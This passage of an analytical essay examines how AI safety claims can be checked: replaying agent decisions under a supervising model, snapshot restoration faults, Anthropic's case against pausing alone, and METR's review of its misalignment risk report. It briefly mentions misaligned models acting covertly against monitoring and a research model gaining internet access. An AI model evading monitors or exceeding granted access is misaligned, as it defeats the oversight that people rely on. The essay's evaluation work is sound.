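A second test by Canale and Soulis comes closer to the question of what was safest on the evidence. A supervising model followed each run and was shown every irreversible action, such as a refund, just before the agent took it. It could replace one action per run and was not told whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, five supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. So in many of these runs, the information available at the time was enough to find a better action.

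Hindsight made a clear difference for one of the four models that took both tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a supervisor. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

Both tests measure whether the agent completed its task. To check a claim about safety, an investigator would have to count harm instead, and serious harm may be rare. The investigator would need roughly 20,000 continuations of each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 4 and 6 injuries per thousand decisions. That may be practical for a short task in a simulated shop, but it would take a lot of computing for an agent that works for hours, and the injury counts would still depend on a model of the plant.

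### Does the restored copy match the original?

Replay is informative about a past decision only if the restored state is the one the agent faced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored copy can look identical and still behave differently. They saved and restored 24 states in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, either 5 or 20 per cent of the time, and compared what happened next with the live run. They used a fixed procedure instead of an AI model to isolate the effect of restoring.

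The restored data matched the saved data exactly, but 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the live run at the lower failure rate, and 20 did at the higher rate. This happened because computers usually take "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots had not recorded each run's position in it. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 runs matched.

An investigator could easily miss this error, because five copies restored from the same snapshot all started from the same wrong position in the sequence and so agreed with one another every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unaltered reference run. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed had been published with one.

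Canale and Soulis's shop avoids this fault because its tools do not behave randomly, and the log check in step 1 would catch many other faults. That check rebuilds states by repeating the recorded steps, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that states rebuilt this way matched the live run in all 24 cases.

The mismatches may not matter much in practice. They never changed the final grade in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, where the procedure kept retrying tools that had failed, and nobody has measured how much they would change an AI agent's behaviour. Comparing both actions from the same restored state is fair for that state. But the agent may have been in a different state when it chose, and the difference could decide the comparison if the harm depended on a tool failing at the wrong moment.

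Restoring the random numbers makes an unchanged run repeat itself, but it does not reveal the single outcome that a different action would have had. After a different action, the agent makes different requests, so the same random numbers affect different events. The investigator therefore has to continue the run from the different action many times to learn how likely each outcome was.

Many agents also rely on models hosted on a company's servers, which may give different answers to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model the same requests with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 of its answers. Four pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but the problem is well known. Shah explains that rounding differs slightly depending on how many requests a server processes together.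 The company may also have changed the model by the time an investigator asks to replay it.

The larger obstacle is that effects outside the computer can't be reversed. Nobody can return a customer to the state they were in before reading an email, or restore a public website that other people have since edited. Shah's method excludes tools with real side effects, and the customers in Canale and Soulis's work are entries in a simulated database. If an agent ran a real chemical plant, replay could show what the agent would have done next, but predicting what the pump would have done would require a physical simulation, whose accuracy would also be open to doubt.

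Even so, human decision-makers are harder to test than AI agents, because nobody can re-run them. When investigators wanted to know whether Flight 1549 could have reached a runway, they had to use other pilots, who knew in advance that the engines would fail. A restored agent has the information it had at the time and no memory of the result. An inspector can remove the production target and watch a thousand copies of the agent decide about the pump. A human manager asked what they would have done without the target can only guess, and already knows that nobody was hurt.

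## AI companies' claims that holding back would be less safe

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that stopping development on its own could be less safe than continuing. Nobody can test this by rerunning a company's decision to keep developing its most powerful models. The company's rivals would have reacted to a different choice, and the disaster people fear has not happened.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections before reaching the next level. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went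 ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe". It reasoned that the least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advanced, and a company that had stopped could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. The last is a reason to expect that the old promise would have forced Anthropic to pause, but it doesn't show that the pause would have been dangerous.

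Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the argument almost word for word. Anthropic also promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its main competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In other situations, it no longer promises to pause on its own, but says it "would strongly consider pausing".

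*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

### What the argument needs

The claim that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe is easy to defend, because one plausible story is enough to support it. To justify carrying on, Anthropic needs the stronger claim that a pause would increase the expected harm. That claim has four premises:

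1. Rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused.
2. Their protections would be weaker than Anthropic's.
3. Anthropic would lose research and influence that make AI safer.
4. That loss would add more risk than the pause removed.

Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The benefits are a reason to build AI, but not a reason to think that building it is the safest option. Amodei also says that a company run as Anthropic intends could make AI less risky than it would be without the company. But even if Anthropic's existence has made the world safer, its refusal to pause now could still make the world more dangerous.

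A reader called RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the choice in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. If *w* is Anthropic's chance of getting there first, the chance of a good outcome is

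- 0.6 + 0.2*w* if Anthropic carries on
- 0.6 if it stops.

On these figures, carrying on is better however small *w* is. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both chances by *x*, carrying on is safer only if 0.2*w* is greater than *x*. If Anthropic had a 30 per cent chance of being first, its presence would do more harm than good if the extra hurry lowered both chances by more than 6 percentage points. Nobody has measured *x*, and much of the dispute is about its size.

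### Would rivals carry on, and with weaker protections?

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Their agreement is only weak evidence against premise 1, because they endorsed a slowdown for the whole industry. An executive can sincerely want that while planning to overtake any company that stops alone. Chinese developers are a further problem, since Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

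Some critics reply that a pause could change what rivals do. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer to slow down is serious. The group then wants governments to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This proposal involves much more than one company's pause, so it doesn't refute premise 1, but it does show that there are options between stopping for good and carrying on.

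Records of how rivals use their computing power would be better evidence than public statements. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. If one company then paused, outsiders could see whether the others moved more of their computing power to research.

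Premise 2 is also hard to check from public information. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest safety report, says that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters. This shows that Anthropic's protections are imperfect, but a rival may have a worse gap that it hasn't found or disclosed. Counting disclosed failures would make companies that disclose more of them look more dangerous.

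A fair comparison would require reviewers with similar access to every company. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to publishing what it knows about competitors' protections, but only if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on the argument that its own systems add little to that risk. It would then also have to describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. These disclosures would be useful in a decision record, but they don't explicitly include an estimate of the risk if Anthropic paused.

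Every leading developer could make the same argument about the others. They can't all be right about premise 2, since at most one company can have stronger protections than all its rivals. Even if one of them is right, everyone may be safer if all of them stop. Anthropic accepts this and calls the situation a collective action problem.

### What would a pausing company lose?

The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is that other companies have copied it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. Amodei adds that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

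Neither observation shows what rivals would have done without Anthropic's example. The policies they copied date from when Anthropic still promised to pause if necessary, so the promise didn't prevent Anthropic from influencing them. But keeping such a promise is much harder than making it, and a company that had stopped training for a year might have more trouble recruiting.

A partial test came in June 2026, when, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. If a short interruption did lasting damage to a company's position, Anthropic should have fallen behind, but in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) described it as winning the race. This is little evidence about a long pause in development, because the interruption affected sales rather than research and Anthropic was not the only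 company affected.

A company that paused training could also continue safety research on the models it has. Whether that would be enough depends on how similar newer models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models' abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, which would make work on old models less useful. Researchers could check this by testing how many of their findings about one generation of models hold for the next.

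Amodei says a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others, though less strongly. This suggests another rejected option, deliberately staying a little behind the leader. If that would be safer than Anthropic's present course, the present course isn't the safest, even if stopping completely would be worse.

### Does the loss outweigh the risk?

Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's own practices are "woefully inadequate", and if that is right, spreading them removes little risk. Spreading them is worth much more if, as Amodei thinks, good practices can make the risks very small.

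In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, who argued with Dawid about counterfactuals.

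Anthropic could be unsafe and still be right that pausing alone would increase the danger, since its rivals might be worse. The accusation that Anthropic is speeding up the race challenges its argument more directly, because that added speed is part of the risk a pause would remove.

Anthropic's defenders answer that it has made real sacrifices. RogerDearnaley notes that it is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Such sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about safety, which supports a claim about which course they thought safest. But the leaders could be sincere and still wrong about the size of the risk.

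Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A financial interest is a reason to give less weight to private estimates that favour carrying on, and more to evidence that outsiders can examine, though it doesn't make the argument false.

Other critics think the danger is too close for a moderate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) are much better. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has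 to stop. The comparison leaves out the other cars, and Anthropic's argument is based entirely on what its rivals would do. Stopping a car protects the people in it even if other drivers keep going, but a catastrophe caused by a rival's AI would affect everyone, including a company that had stopped.

A year without a catastrophe would not settle the dispute, because Anthropic could credit its own caution and its critics could credit luck.

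### What the pauses of 2026 tested

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of the company's training. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work by itself for a week or two and then resume. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers afterwards, so the pauses can't have weakened its position very much.

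OpenAI's eleven-day pause is a poor test of what would happen if a company stopped for a year. Rivals had little time to change their plans, and recruits had little reason to go elsewhere. OpenAI was also responding to its own problems, and it never offered to extend the pause if other companies joined.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

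Anthropic evidently believes that a six-week delay improves safety, even though its rivals have not promised to match it. So its argument against pausing on its own must apply only to longer or more complete pauses. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up nearly half the lead. Anthropic could make its argument easier to check by saying roughly how long a pause could last before it did more harm than good, and why.

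The claim of a delay assumes that pretraining would otherwise have started in November. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone suggested in reply that an employee would expose a fake delay. A training schedule written before the decision would be better evidence, and Anthropic could show it to the outside evaluators who, according to Amodei, have begun working inside the company.

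#### How a delay of six weeks becomes 2 to 3 days

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a different policy, which would make a company wait before using each new model for its own research. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

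A much simpler calculation than the group's own shows how this works. Suppose that a new model would make research *s* times as fast, and that the company gets it 42 days late. Research continues at the old speed in the meantime, so the time lost is

42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days

The company loses about 2.4 days if the new model makes research 6 per cent faster, 14 days if it makes research 50 per cent faster, and 21 days if it doubles the speed. This simple calculation ignores the six more weeks of research that a model started later can use. That research could make it better than the model Anthropic would have started in November, which would reduce the loss.

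The group's estimates for other measures show how much depends on whether research continues and how often a delay recurs.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
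| Limit research on capabilities to 15 per cent of computing power | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

The third estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. The last comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it rough.

Nobody will observe the 2 to 3 days, because the dangerous capabilities will arrive on only one date. Comparing that date with forecasts could not confirm the estimate either, because the forecasts are uncertain by far more than a few days. But observations could contradict the assumptions behind the estimate. Anthropic could randomly assign some researchers to use the new model and others the old one, then compare their progress. If the new model doubled researchers' speed, the estimate would probably be too low, unless the late start had also made the model much better. To test for that, Anthropic could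 train two small models, one with its methods from November and one with those from January, and measure the difference.

The estimate is also of little use in judging whether the delay was a good decision. Anthropic said it aimed to make one model safer and more secure, which it might achieve even if the field as a whole hardly slowed down. If the delay sets progress back by only a few days, it is a poor test of the claim that Anthropic would lose its influence if it really paused.

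### METR's review of the low-risk claim

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also expects its monitoring to prevent much of the harm that could still result.

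METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or prevented its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

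Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

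So METR accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. Risk that is low because a model's capabilities are limited may not stay low, since Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If METR had found the safeguards convincing, they might also have offered some reassurance about the next model.

Two further METR publications, from November, concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. The reviewers had much more access for these, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence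 METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

METR was checking whether the risk was low, which is a different question from whether Anthropic had chosen the safest course. Leave aside, for simplicity, any effect Anthropic has on the speed of the race. Then carrying on is safer than pausing alone if the risk from Anthropic's own work is smaller than the extra risk from rivals during a pause. Some invented figures show that the two questions can have different answers:

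| Risk from Anthropic's own work if it carries on | Extra risk from rivals if it pauses | Is Anthropic's own risk low? | Safer of the two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | Yes | Pausing |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | Yes | Carrying on |
| 10% | 4% | No | Pausing |
| 10% | 12% | No | Carrying on |

METR's reviews provide evidence about the first column but not the second. A low figure in the first column helps Anthropic's case, because a smaller loss of research and influence would then be enough to outweigh it. But it doesn't show that there would be any such loss.

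According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covers the other side of the comparison, the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, in a separate section. To check whether carrying on was the safest course, an auditor would have to test that section as closely as METR tested the others and compare several kinds of pause and slowdown. The auditor would also need to know how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers would respond to each one, and Anthropic can give a reviewer access only to its own files, not to its rivals' plans.
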